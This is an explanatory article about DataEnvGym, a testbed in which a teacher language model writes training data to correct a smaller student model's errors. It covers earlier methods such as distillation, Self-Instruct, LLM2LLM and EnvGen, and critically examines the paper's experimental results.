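# DataEnvGym: AI agents that write training data for other models

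## How models were taught with generated data before October 2024

DataEnvGym is a software testbed for AI systems that teach other AI systems. A teacher model receives a report on the mistakes of a smaller student model and writes new training examples to correct them. The software trains the student on those examples, tests it again and returns the results to the teacher, and the cycle repeats. Zaid Khan, Elias Stengel-Eskin, Jaemin Cho and Mohit Bansal, of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, posted the paper *DataEnvGym* in October 2024. It was a Spotlight paper at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. The testbed covers mathematics, programming, questions about images and the use of software tools, and it offers the teacher three environments that differ in how much structure they impose.

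### The manual cycle

Khan and colleagues wanted to automate the creation of training data, which people still directed by hand. For example, a company might want to use a small language model for school mathematics. Engineers test it on several hundred questions, and one that it gets wrong is about a $50 coat. A shop cuts the coat's price by 20% and later raises the reduced price by 20%. The model answers that the coat now costs $50, but the correct answer is $48, because the second 20% applies to $40.

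An engineer who reads this and a dozen similar failures has to guess the cause. The model may be treating percentages as fixed amounts that cancel out, losing track of the intermediate price, or taking "raises" to mean a return to the old price. The engineer picks the first explanation, writes or commissions a few hundred questions about successive percentage changes, trains the model on them and runs the test again. If the score has not changed, either the guess was wrong or the questions were poor, and the engineer starts over.

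The training step in this cycle is finetuning. The model has already learned from an enormous body of text, and finetuning slightly adjusts its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) using a much smaller set of examples. Each example here pairs a question with the worked solution the model should produce. Examples written by a model instead of people are called synthetic data. The small model that gets the coat question wrong is the student, and a model that supplies its training examples is the teacher.

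For Llama 3, a family of language models released in 2024, Meta's engineers identified the model's weaknesses and decided how to address them, while the model generated most of the new data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how they drew up a taxonomy of mathematical skills, found the ones where the model under-performed, and asked people for questions that would teach those skills. For programming, they listed the faults they saw during development, such as syntax errors and trouble fixing bugs, and generated more than 2.7 million synthetic examples, which cost less than human annotation and did not depend on annotators' expertise. When they noticed that the model wrote worse PHP than Python, they had it translate Python programs into PHP and trained it on the translations.

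*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also reports that the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters improved significantly when they trained on data from a larger, more competent model. The largest version, with 405 billion, gained nothing from training on its own output in early experiments and sometimes got worse. The engineers therefore ran the generated programs against tests, showed the model the error messages, and kept only the dialogues that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but right after correction. This method works for code because a computer can execute it, but there is no such check for the answer to a newly invented question about a coat.

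### Copying a larger model, or learning from one's own output

Training a small model on a large model's answers is known as knowledge distillation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name, and credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version. Their concern was cost: the most accurate systems were too expensive to run for large numbers of users. A network that classifies images computes a raw score zᵢ for each possible class and turns the scores into probabilities:

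qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here T, the temperature, normally equals 1. In an example from *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a network that classifies an image as a dog gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, "wolf" 0.06, "fox" 0.02 and "turtle" one in ten billion. The probabilities of the wrong classes are informative because they show that this dog looks a little like a wolf and nothing like a turtle, but at T = 1 the smallest have almost no effect on training. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together. At T = 2, the wolf's probability rises from a fifteenth of the dog's to about a quarter. In distillation, the large network produces these softened probabilities for a collection of inputs, called the transfer set, and the small network learns to reproduce them.

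Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits. A smaller one made 146 errors after ordinary training, and 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. They then repeated the training with every 3 removed from the transfer set, the examples on which the small network learns to match the large one. The small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test once they had raised its bias for that class by an amount tuned on the test set. So a student can learn to recognise a class that is missing from a fixed transfer set, at least when it sees the full probabilities.

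Users of the strongest commercial language models often cannot see those probabilities or the parameters behind them, so distillation came to mean copying finished text. A teacher model answers a long list of questions, and the student finetunes on the answers. In *Lion*, Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2023) described this as a one-way transfer that doesn't account for where the student falls short. If the list has three questions about successive percentage changes, the student trains on three, regardless of how many it needs.

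A model can also write the questions. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step, their program showed GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, eight instructions from the pool as examples and had it write more. Six of the eight came from people and two from the model, once it had written some. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for each new instruction. The program added an instruction to the pool only if its wording differed enough from those already there, and it repeated the process until the pool held about 52,000 instructions.

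When one of the researchers checked 200 of the generated examples, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. Finetuning GPT-3 on this material still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, on a measure of word overlap with reference answers. InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained with human-written data, scored 40.8. The low starting point explains part of the jump. Wang and colleagues found that the original GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point, and an example with a wrong answer can still teach a model to reply in the right form. Such examples are less help with a skill the model lacks, such as calculating successive percentages, because the model will probably write wrong solutions to its own questions.

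The student's errors did not affect the choice of questions in either method. In distillation, the people running it fixed the list beforehand, and in Self-Instruct, random draws from the pool shaped each new batch. A student that failed the coat question would have received the same training data as one that had already mastered percentages.

### Recipes that used the student's errors

Some researchers had used feedback from the student model to guide data generation before DataEnvGym. Jiang and colleagues gave each instruction to both ChatGPT and the student, then asked ChatGPT to score the two answers. An instruction counted as hard if the student scored at least one point lower, and ChatGPT wrote new instructions of the same type. It also wrote an equal number based on the easy instructions, to keep the student from forgetting what it knew. After three rounds, the student, with 13 billion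 parameters, beat Vicuna, a leading open model of the same size, by 55.4% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. That comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback, because the two models were trained on different data.

Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2LLM*, came closer to the manual cycle. They finetuned a student model on a small set of real questions, tested it on the same questions, and gave the ones it got wrong to a teacher model, which wrote new questions on the same idea with different content. The question about the coat might become one about a town whose population falls by 10% and then grows by 10%. Ordinary finetuning on 74 grade-school mathematics problems gave 0.99% accuracy, and adding 391 generated problems raised it to 19.56%. With all 7,473 problems in the dataset, accuracy rose less, from 36.01% to 41.24%. The method seems to help most where real examples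 are scarce. The researchers showed the teacher only failures on the original questions, because some generated questions contained logical errors that would have spread to new ones.

Both methods follow a fixed procedure of finding the failures and writing more questions like them. The engineer in the coat example could also decide that several different errors had one cause, give one skill more examples than another, or drop a type of question that was not working.

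### Games that adapt to the learner

Research on game-playing agents had dealt with a similar problem for longer. These agents learn by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), and what they learn depends on the worlds in which they practise. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed that developers leave some settings open, such as the position of the walls in a maze, and let an algorithm fill them in to suit the agent's current ability. Random settings rarely produce a real maze, while an algorithm rewarded only for lowering the agent's score builds mazes with no route to the goal. The paper's method, PAIRED, trains a rival agent alongside the learner and rewards the maze-builder for the rival's score minus the learner's, a difference called regret. The builder gets no reward for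 an impossible maze, because both agents fail. Because agents score more for quick solutions, the builder gets the most reward for the easiest maze that the rival can solve and the learner cannot. As the learner improves, the mazes get harder. In a hand-designed labyrinth that none of the agents had trained on, PAIRED's learners reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents whose builder only lowered their scores and none for agents trained on random layouts.

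Four years later, *EnvGen* (Zala, Cho and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to adjust the settings. It came from the same group as DataEnvGym, and Cho and Bansal are authors of both papers. Its main test was Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements. Some achievements, such as collecting wood, take a few steps, while others require a long chain of them: making an iron pickaxe requires a table, a wooden pickaxe, a stone pickaxe, a furnace, coal and iron. An agent that explores by trial and error seldom completes such a chain, so it seldom earns the reward it needs to learn how.

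Each cycle of EnvGen has four steps.

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the game, its rules and the settings open to change (the terrain, the items the agent starts with, the chance of finding certain objects), and fills in a template for several custom worlds.
2. A small agent, with about 4 million parameters, trains in those worlds for 120,000 steps.
3. The agent trains for another 120,000 steps in the ordinary game, so that it does not adapt only to the artificial worlds, and then takes a test that measures its success rate on every achievement.
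4. The success rates go back to GPT-4, which writes new worlds with more practice in the weak skills.

In one run, the agent was poor at collecting coal after the first cycle, and GPT-4 designed a world for practising that. After the next cycle, the weak point was the stone pickaxe. After four cycles, the agent trained for a million steps in the ordinary game, and Zala and colleagues computed its score over those steps.

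| How the small agent trained before the last million steps | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary game, for the same number of steps | 26.4% |
| Generated worlds in order of difficulty | 26.8% |
| Generated worlds chosen because the agent did badly in them | 26.8% |
| Generated worlds that never changed | 29.9% |
| Generated worlds adapted to the agent's results (EnvGen) | 32.2% |

An agent that consulted GPT-4 at every move scored 27.3%. It made about 2,700 GPT-4 calls per game, which cost around $270, while EnvGen made four calls in all of training.

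Of the 5.8 points that EnvGen gained over ordinary training, 3.5 came from generated worlds that stayed the same, and adapting the worlds to feedback added the other 2.3. The score is a kind of average that gives heavy weight to rarely completed achievements. On plain average reward, fixed and adapted worlds tied at 12.6, so adaptation seems to have helped the agent with achievements it seldom completed, without raising its total reward. More frequent feedback did not help, as forty shorter cycles gave a score of 30.8%.

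### The missing testbed

The game Crafter has a list of skills and code that detects each one, and the teacher only has to fill in a template. School mathematics has none of these. The coat question isn't labeled as a test of successive percentage changes, and the teacher has to invent both a sensible question and a correct solution. The same is true of programming, and for questions about images, somebody must produce the images too.

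Khan and colleagues argued that automating the manual cycle required environments that could simulate all of it, from the student's test results to new data and back. They wrote that earlier work on generated environments had mostly used simple games with a few predefined actions and skills, and had aimed to improve the student rather than the teacher. Researchers had no shared testbed for comparing teachers of mathematics, code or questions about images. Lion and LLM2LLM had used different methods, students and data, so comparing their scores could not show which way of choosing questions worked better.

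## How the teaching loop and its three environments work

DataEnvGym divides the manual cycle between an environment and an agent. The environment contains the student and the code that trains and tests it. The agent is the teacher. It has a policy that decides what data to make and an engine that turns that decision into finished training examples. Khan and colleagues treat teaching as a sequence of decisions because the data from one round changes the student that the teacher works with in the next.

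### One round of teaching

Each round has four steps. The subscript t is the number of the round, starting from 0.

1. The policy draws up a plan: pₜ ~ π(pₜ | sₜ). The state sₜ is the report on the student's current performance, π is the policy and pₜ is the plan. The vertical bar means "given", and the tilde means that the policy draws the plan from a range of possible plans, so the same report can lead to different ones.
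2. The engine carries out the plan: dₜ = Engine(pₜ), where dₜ is the new batch of training examples.
3. The trainer finetunes the student on the batch: mₜ₊₁ = Train(mₜ, dₜ). Here mₜ is the student before this round's training and mₜ₊₁ is the student after it.
4. The evaluator tests the new student: sₜ₊₁ = Eval(mₜ₊₁). The result is the state for the next round.

In the coat example, s₀ would contain the student's test results, including the coat question, the student's answer of $50 and the correct answer of $48. The plan p₀ might list ten questions about successive percentage changes, and d₀ would be those questions with worked solutions. If the student still answers $50 after training, the coat question appears again in s₁.

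Training uses the standard loss for language models, a penalty that finetuning tries to reduce. For a question x whose solution consists of the tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁ to yₙ, the penalty is

−Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the student gives to each token after reading the question and the solution so far. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the penalty, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.3. The student therefore learns from the teacher's finished text, without the softened probabilities that Hinton and colleagues used, although users of DataEnvGym can substitute a training method that includes them.

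DataEnvGym measures the teacher's skill, so it treats the teacher as the agent and the student as part of the environment, even though the student is the model that learns. Research on games similarly treats the player as the agent and the game as the environment. The teacher acts by writing data to train the student, and the student's performance is the teacher's reward. A researcher can keep the student, the test questions and the training code the same while trying different teachers, which gives the controlled comparison that was missing between Lion and LLM2LLM.

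The software has the same structure. In the short example that Khan and colleagues published with their code, the user builds an environment from a set of mathematics questions and a student model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. A single function then uses the environment and a teacher to run an episode, which is a full series of rounds. The teacher writes 120 examples per round, ten for each call to a language model. The limits are ten rounds and 1,000 examples, and the ninth round takes the total past 1,000.

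The three environments differ in what the teacher sees and what it may decide.

| Environment | What the teacher sees | What the teacher decides | Supplied policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Ended | A list of the student's graded answers | The content of every training example | GPT-4o with a prompt |
| Skill-List | Graded answers grouped by skill | The content of every training example | GPT-4o with a prompt |
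| Skill-Tree | Results for each skill, and a tree of its subskills | For each skill, whether to add subskills or change how much data each one gets | A script |

### An image question in the Open-Ended environment

The Open-Ended environment gives the teacher the least help. The teacher has to work out from an unsorted list of answers what kind of data the student needs, and then specify each example. The engine does little more than format the examples and, for questions about images, produce the pictures.

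One of the questions in *dataenvgym gqa raw*, a dataset that accompanies the testbed, is "What color is the table to the right of the garbage bin?" The correct answer is "black". It comes from GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs. The student for this task is PaliGemma, a model with 3 billion parameters that takes both images and text. Suppose that it answers "brown". (This answer, and the training example that follows, are illustrative.)

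The supplied policy inserts the question, the student's answer and the correct answer into a prompt for GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. GPT-4o must return training examples with four fields. The first, "inferred_weak_skill", is a short explanation of why the student went wrong and how the new data will fix it. The next three are an instruction (here a question), a description of an image and the correct response. The explanation comes first to give GPT-4o a chance to think, because a language model writes from beginning to end and its diagnosis can influence the question that follows.

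The student may have looked at the wrong table, mixed up left and right, failed to find the bin, or named a common colour for tables. The published prompt has no field for the photograph, so unless the software attaches it separately, GPT-4o can only guess from the text which explanation is right.

Suppose GPT-4o infers that the student confuses left and right. It might write the question "What color is the chair to the left of the lamp?", describe a living room with a red chair to the left of a floor lamp and a white chair to the right, and give the answer "red". The engine sends the description to SDXL-Turbo, a model that generates images from text. If SDXL-Turbo puts the red chair on the wrong side, the student will train on a false answer.

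The trainer finetunes PaliGemma on the picture, question and answer, together with the rest of the batch. The evaluator then tests it on the validation set, a fixed set of questions used to track progress during a run. For GQA, this set has five questions from each of 100 types, all about real photographs, so training on generated living rooms raises the validation score only if the improvement carries over to real photographs.

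If the student still gets the table wrong, the question returns in the next state and the policy fills in the same prompt. The prompt has no field for the data GPT-4o wrote in earlier rounds or for how that data affected the student. An engineer whose exercises on left and right had failed would try another explanation, but with this prompt GPT-4o would do so only by chance or because the student's wrong answer had changed.

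### Sorting mistakes by skill

The Skill-List environment groups the student's answers by the skill each question requires. The teacher still specifies every training example, but works on one skill at a time. For mathematics, the prompt to GPT-4o contains the student's mistakes on a single skill and instructions to write new problems with worked solutions. Seeing the coat question next to other failures with percentages could help GPT-4o tell a general weakness from a single slip. If the student made no mistakes on a skill, the instructions are to write data that will help with harder examples.

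A user can supply the list of skills. Otherwise, a skill discovery module produces one from the validation questions at the start of the run, using a method from *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs* (Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues, 2024). In the first stage of that method, GPT-4 gives each question in a dataset a skill name and a reason for it. One question asked for the radius of the circle inscribed in a triangle whose area is numerically equal to its perimeter. GPT-4 named the skill "understanding_of_triangle_properties_and_circle_radius_calculation", which is accurate but so specific that few other questions will share it. This stage produced about 5,000 skill names for the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics.

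In the second stage, GPT-4 merged similar names into broader categories, which left 117 skills for MATH. It then assigned each question to a category, placing the triangle problem under "understanding_of_triangles". DataEnvGym's version asks the language model to sort the full list of names into non-overlapping categories. Its categories are much broader, with 12 skills for MATH, 13 for GQA and 15 for LiveCodeBench, the programming benchmark.

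Didolkar and colleagues tested the skill labels by using them to choose worked examples for GPT-4 to read before it answered a question. GPT-4 solved 53.88% of MATH problems when the examples shared the question's skill and 50.31% when they shared only its topic, such as algebra or geometry, so the labels contain information that the broad topics lack. The labels, which GPT-4 wrote, also helped Mixtral, a weaker model. But choosing examples for a prompt is an easier test of the labels than diagnosing a student, because a student can fail two questions for different reasons even when both need the same skill.

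The categories can also be redundant. For a set of grade-school problems, GPT-4's final list had separate entries for "percentage_calculation" and "percentage_calculations", and for "multiplication_and_addition" and "addition_and_multiplication". A teacher using such a list could find the coat question under one heading and a nearly identical failure under another, and underestimate how often the student makes the mistake.

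The tool-use benchmark, MnMs, tests whether a model can plan a task that needs several software tools. Khan and colleagues counted each combination of tools as a skill, because their usual procedure produced skills that had little to do with the tools. This created far more skills than the data budget could cover, so they randomly sampled from those on which the student did not already have near-perfect accuracy.

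### Growing a skill tree

A skill such as "Algebra" covers many abilities, and a student can be good at some and bad at others. The Skill-Tree environment therefore divides each skill into subskills. Each skill is the root of a tree, its subskills are the branches, and the set of trees is called a skill forest. Each tree records the student's performance on each subskill and the number of training examples allocated to it.

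In each round of this environment, the teacher chooses one of two actions for each skill and no longer writes or specifies questions. "Explore" adds subskills by giving a language model the skill and its existing subskills and asking it for different ones. "Exploit" changes how many examples each existing subskill gets. The engine then has GPT-4o write the number of examples the tree specifies for each subskill.

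For mathematics, GPT-4o writes a problem, a step-by-step solution and a final answer, and the prompt can include the problems it has already written. For programming, it writes the problem in one call and solves it in another. It is instructed to propose only problems it can solve. This is a weaker safeguard than running the solutions against tests, as Meta's engineers did for Llama 3.

The supplied policy for this environment works in two phases. In the growth phase, it alternates between explore and exploit until the tree has a set number of subskills, and each exploit action resets the allocations to zero. In the filling phase, it uses only exploit, adding examples in limited steps until every subskill reaches the same maximum.

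The table below follows an "Algebra" tree through five actions. The numbers are illustrative, with a maximum of four subskills, 10 examples for each new subskill, and a filling phase that adds at most 20 examples per subskill at a time until each has 40. Linear equations and factorisation are examples from the paper, and the other two subskills are invented.

| Action | Linear equations | Polynomial factorisation | Systems of equations | Quadratic inequalities |
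|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Explore: add two subskills | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| 2. Exploit: reset to zero | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 3. Explore: add two more | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4. Exploit: begin filling | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5. Exploit: finish filling | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Suppose the student solves 90% of the linear equations and 20% of the quadratic inequalities. A teacher that used these results might move 30 examples from linear equations to quadratic inequalities, leaving 10 and 70. The supplied policy would still give 40 examples to each.

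### What the supplied teachers do with the results

Unlike the game-playing agents, none of the teachers supplied with DataEnvGym learns from its reward. In the Open-Ended and Skill-List environments, the policy is GPT-4o with a prompt, and its parameters stay fixed. It receives the student's results as text, and a successful batch doesn't make it a better teacher in the next run. DataEnvGym can be used to train a teacher on its reward, and Khan and colleagues supplied the untrained teachers as baselines.

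The Skill-Tree policy depends even less on the student. In the paper's appendix, the policy is a script that makes decisions based on how many subskills the tree has and how full they are. The paper nevertheless describes the exploit action as a way to adjust allocations according to performance, and the split between the two actions as a way to give more data to skills where it has helped before. The published prompts for generating this environment's questions include the subskill's name and, depending on the task, sample questions or earlier problems, but not the student's mistakes. With the published script and prompts, this teacher would produce the same kind of data for a student that failed every quadratic inequality as for one that solved them all.

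The paper's comparison between "With State" and "No State" teachers therefore tests different things in different environments. In the Open-Ended and Skill-List environments, the No State teacher receives random training questions instead of the student's errors, so the comparison tests whether knowing the errors helps. In the Skill-Tree environment, the No State teacher chooses between explore and exploit with equal probability, so the comparison is between an orderly way of building the tree and a random one.

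### The case for skills

Khan and colleagues accept that a teacher may do better without a skill list, because it can teach whatever it teaches best. They still argue that skills may be preferable or even necessary in some cases, mainly because they give the user control. For example, a company that sells a tutor for percentages may care little about an improvement in geometry. With skills, the company can specify which ones it wants and decide whether to concentrate the data on a few or spread it over many. In the Open-Ended environment, it can't control which examples GPT-4o writes.

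DataEnvGym also argues that skills make the teacher's behaviour easier to follow, because a user can see which skills are receiving data and where training has the most effect. The Open-Ended teacher writes an "inferred_weak_skill" for each example, but hundreds of separate explanations are harder to review than a dozen skills with a score next to each. In both cases a language model writes the labels, and even a clear label may misidentify the student model's weakness.

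Because people can read the skills, a person could also take over from the teacher, or hand the work back to it. The Skill-Tree environment suits this best. Someone who knows the subject could look at the algebra results and add a subskill or move part of the budget, without writing any problems. In the Open-Ended environment, they would have to specify every training example by hand, which is much of the labour that DataEnvGym was meant to remove.

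The paper argues for these benefits but does not test them on people. Its experiments measure how much the students improve, and none has users predict what a teacher will do, steer it towards a chosen skill or take its place for a few rounds. The closest experiment replaced the discovered skills for GQA with human-written labels, and again measured the student's accuracy.

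## What the experiments showed about student feedback

Khan and colleagues ran each kind of teacher with and without access to the student's results and compared how much the students improved. The students were PaliGemma for GQA, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) for MATH and Llama 3 (8 billion) for LiveCodeBench. The researchers wanted students that could do the task but still had room to improve. Gemma 2 was too weak for LiveCodeBench, and Meta had already trained Llama 3 so heavily on mathematics that more data was unlikely to help. GPT-4o wrote the training data in all the main runs.

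After each run, the researchers picked the round with the highest validation score and gave that round's student the final test.

### Gains with and without the student's results

The scores below are percentages of correct answers, and the gains are in percentage points.

| Teacher | GQA | MATH | LiveCodeBench | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before teaching) | 44.18 | 15.78 | 16.50 | – |
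| Open-Ended, No State | 43.48 | 19.78 | 16.50 | 1.10 |
| Open-Ended, With State | 47.90 | 23.44 | 18.91 | 4.60 |
| Skill-List, No State | 43.48 | 19.78 | 16.50 | 1.10 |
| Skill-List, With State | 48.18 | 19.48 | 18.25 | 3.15 |
| Skill-Tree, No State | 49.53 | 17.15 | 16.50 | 2.24 |
| Skill-Tree, With State | 49.76 | 18.90 | 17.75 | 3.32 |

The No State rows for Open-Ended and Skill-List are identical because, without the student's results, the two teachers are the same.

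All the With State teachers improved their students, and they beat their No State counterparts in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was MATH in the Skill-List environment, where the No State teacher, which did not use the student's mistakes, did better by 0.30 percentage points, or 15 of the test's 5,000 problems.

The effect of training data generated without student feedback varied by subject. On MATH, Gemma 2 gained 4 points from extra problems and worked solutions that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any of the student's mistakes. The same approach slightly lowered the score on GQA and did not change it on LiveCodeBench.

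The evidence that feedback helps comes from two environments, Open-Ended and Skill-List, where the average advantage was 3.50 points and 2.05 points respectively. The Skill-Tree teacher's advantage of 1.08 points is weak evidence about feedback, because its policy is a fixed script.

The environments are harder to compare with each other because the teachers wrote different amounts of data. On MATH, the Open-Ended teacher achieved the largest gain with the least data. Its best student trained on 752 examples, compared with about 2,100 in Skill-List and 2,800 in Skill-Tree. The Open-Ended teacher also led on LiveCodeBench, but it used about 1,600 examples there, compared with 675 in Skill-List, so the extra data could explain its lead.

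A round also costs more when it produces more examples. With the settings in the short example that Khan and colleagues published with their code, a round takes about 12 calls to GPT-4o, and a nine-round run takes about 108. For questions about images, each example also needs a generated picture.

### Stronger teachers, fresh data and better skill labels

Feedback on a student's mistakes is of little use if the teacher model can't write good problems about them. Khan and colleagues repeated the With State runs with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, as the teacher. The average gain fell from 4.60 to 0.78 points in the Open-Ended environment, from 3.15 to 1.48 in Skill-List and from 3.32 to 1.81 in Skill-Tree. On MATH in the Open-Ended environment, GPT-4o-mini produced no gain when given all of the student's mistakes, while GPT-4o had produced a gain of 4 points when given none.

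GPT-4o-mini, the weaker teacher, did best in the environments with skills, perhaps because they leave less for it to work out. The first version of the paper slightly overstates its average gain in Skill-List, giving 1.75 points instead of 1.48, because it lists a LiveCodeBench rise from 16.50 to 17.25 as 1.25 points instead of 0.75. The corrected average is still well above the Open-Ended result.

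The third version of the paper added several experiments. One used NaturalBench, a set of questions about ordinary photographs that people find easy and vision models often get wrong. Another used MnMs, the tool-use benchmark, where the supplied teachers again improved the student. However, the recall (the share of the correct items that the student found) reported for the No State teacher on MnMs does not match the gain stated for it, so the size of the With State advantage on that benchmark is uncertain.

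Another added experiment tested whether students improved because of the new data or because they trained longer. The researchers trained the student on a fraction of the data but repeated it more often, keeping the total amount of training the same.

| Training | GQA | MATH | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.18 | 15.78 | 16.50 |
| 10% of the data (MATH) or 20% (the others), many passes | 42.79 | 13.98 | 15.00 |
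| All the data, three passes | 47.90 | 23.44 | 18.91 |

For MATH, the smaller set was about 75 problems, and the student trained on them 30 times. In all three subjects, the student ended up worse than before. This rules out extra training time as the cause of the gains, but it does not show that the data had to come in rounds. GPT-4o might have done as well by writing all 752 problems at the start, but the experiment did not test this.

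The added material also reports how accurately each student answered the teacher's next batch of questions before training on it. Accuracy on mathematics and images rose unevenly over the rounds. The student was therefore learning to answer the kind of question the teacher writes, and the test scores indicate how much of that learning carried over to real questions.

In the Skill-Tree environment, Gemma 2 improved more on some mathematical skills than on others. Khan and colleagues plotted the gain on each skill against the average difficulty of its problems, which MATH rates from 1 to 5. Gains peaked at a difficulty of around 3.5. Performance hardly changed on calculus and optimisation, which were among the hardest skills, and got worse on trigonometry, which counted as easy in this data. Skills that were common in the training data gained more than rare ones. The researchers suggest that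 the student had little left to learn about easy skills, while GPT-4o may have struggled to write good problems for hard or rare ones, or written problems that were too hard for the student. They compare the pattern to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from problems slightly beyond what they can solve alone. The pattern is tentative because it comes from only a dozen skills and one run.

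The largest improvement in any of these experiments came from better skill labels. When the Skill-List teacher for GQA used human-written skill categories instead of ones discovered by a language model, PaliGemma gained 8.84 points rather than 4.00, reaching 53.02. MATH has no human-written skill labels, so DataEnvGym approximated them by running skill discovery on the test problems themselves. The student scored 19.52 with these labels and 18.25 with the ordinary ones.

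The second of those figures is doubtful. The main results give 19.48 for the same student, teacher and environment, which would shrink the benefit of better labels on MATH to 0.04 points, or two problems. A score of 18.25% would also mean 912.5 correct answers out of 5,000. The Skill-List score on LiveCodeBench is 18.25 too, so someone may have copied it from the wrong column. The evidence for better labels therefore comes from GQA.

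### Chance variation and a possible leak from the test

The tables give one score per setting, with no error bars or repeated runs. A second run would produce different training data, because GPT-4o's output varies, and probably a different score. Even with a fixed student, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. The standard error, the typical size of that variation, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

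where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. LiveCodeBench's test has 400 problems, so a score of 17% has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The With State gains there were 2.41, 1.75 and 1.25 points, or roughly ten, seven and five problems. Because the same questions were used before and after teaching, the error in a gain could be smaller than this suggests, but differences of a few problems are weak evidence. (The 18.91 is itself odd, since a single attempt at 400 problems can only give multiples of 0.25.) On MATH the standard error is about 0.6 points, so the choice of questions can't easily explain the Open-Ended teacher's lead of 3.66 points over No State. Variation between training runs still might.

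Khan and colleagues also show students generally improving from round to round, but they cut off each curve once the score had fallen for several rounds. This may make the upward trend look more reliable than it would in a complete record.

A more specific problem with MATH is that the final test may include the validation problems on which the teacher saw the student's mistakes. The researchers drew the validation set from MATH's official test problems, taking 50 from each combination of five difficulty levels and seven topics, for a total of up to 1,750. They then used the official test set of 5,000 problems for the final scores, and the paper does not say that they removed the validation problems first. The published example code doesn't show whether they did, because it runs the teaching loop on a validation split and contains no final test.

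The scores suggest that the final MATH test still included the 1,750 validation problems. On the full set of 5,000 problems, every percentage score is a multiple of 0.02, and nine of the eleven different MATH scores in the experiments described here fit that pattern. If the test had left out the validation problems, only about half would fit by chance. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark for agents that write training data, also lists DataEnvGym among the testbeds that do not enforce a separation between training and evaluation data.

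An overlap would favour the With State teacher. If the coat question were in both sets, GPT-4o would see it with the correct answer and could write several problems just like it. The student would then get the coat question again in the final test. The No State teacher works from random training questions, so it would not see the coat question beforehand. Its student could still benefit a little, because the researchers choose the best round by validation score, but so could every other student.

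With the Open-Ended teacher, the With State student solved 183 more MATH problems than the No State student. For the overlap between the validation and test sets to explain the whole lead, the With State student would have to score about 10.5 points higher on the 1,750 shared problems and no higher on the rest. That is possible, but two other results count against it. The Skill-List teacher also saw mistakes from the shared problems and had no advantage over No State. Feedback also helped on GQA and LiveCodeBench, where the validation and test questions came from separate sets, so the overlap can't explain the advantage there. It does make the size of the MATH result unreliable.

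The experiments also did not include a human engineer teaching the same students with the same budget. They show that GPT-4o can do some of the engineering work that Khan and colleagues set out to automate, but not how well it does that work compared with an engineer.

### A controlled test of guided data

Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) later compared equal amounts of guided and unguided data in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*. They used four student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each on its own dataset: grade-school mathematics (GSM8k), the easier levels of MATH, logic puzzles (ProntoQA), and the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They ran each method three times.

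In every round, the student answers a pool of existing questions and a selection rule picks 1,000 of them. The teacher, which is GPT-4o for every task except the Game of 24, writes a new question based on each one and then a worked solution. The researchers add these to the data from earlier rounds and train a fresh copy of the original student on the whole collection, so the order in which the data arrived does not affect training. If the rule picks at random, the student has no influence on the data, just as if all of it had been generated in advance. The DataEnvGym experiments did not include this condition.

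Random selection needed 33% to 100% more examples than the best guided method to reach the same score. If the guided method needed 3,000 examples, for instance, random selection would need about 4,000 to 6,000.

The most effective rule overall was also one of the cheapest. It measures how uncertain the student is about its own answer:

u(x) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(ŷᵢ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷᵢ₋₁)

This is the usual training penalty, averaged over the tokens and applied to the student's own answer (ŷ₁ to ŷₙ) instead of the correct one. The rule picks the questions with the highest values. A student that writes "$50" for the coat with high confidence gets a low value even though the answer is wrong, while one that gives similar probabilities to $48 and $50 gets a high value.

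This rule did about as well as having a large language model judge the student's answers, and often better. Judging takes much more computation because the large model has to answer each question itself and then score both answers. Kessler and colleagues also tested Lion's mix of easy and hard questions, which relies on such a judge, and found it little better than random selection overall. A reward model, trained to rate answers, did worse than random selection on the Game of 24, where it favoured long answers.

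Picking questions that the student got wrong, as LLM2LLM does, comes closest to the feedback that DataEnvGym gives its teachers. It matched the uncertainty rule on the easier MATH problems and the Game of 24, and did as well as the best methods on the logic puzzles, but it did much worse than picking at random on grade-school mathematics. Wrong answers are therefore a useful guide in some subjects and a harmful one in others, which makes it less surprising that the Skill-List teacher failed to beat No State on MATH.

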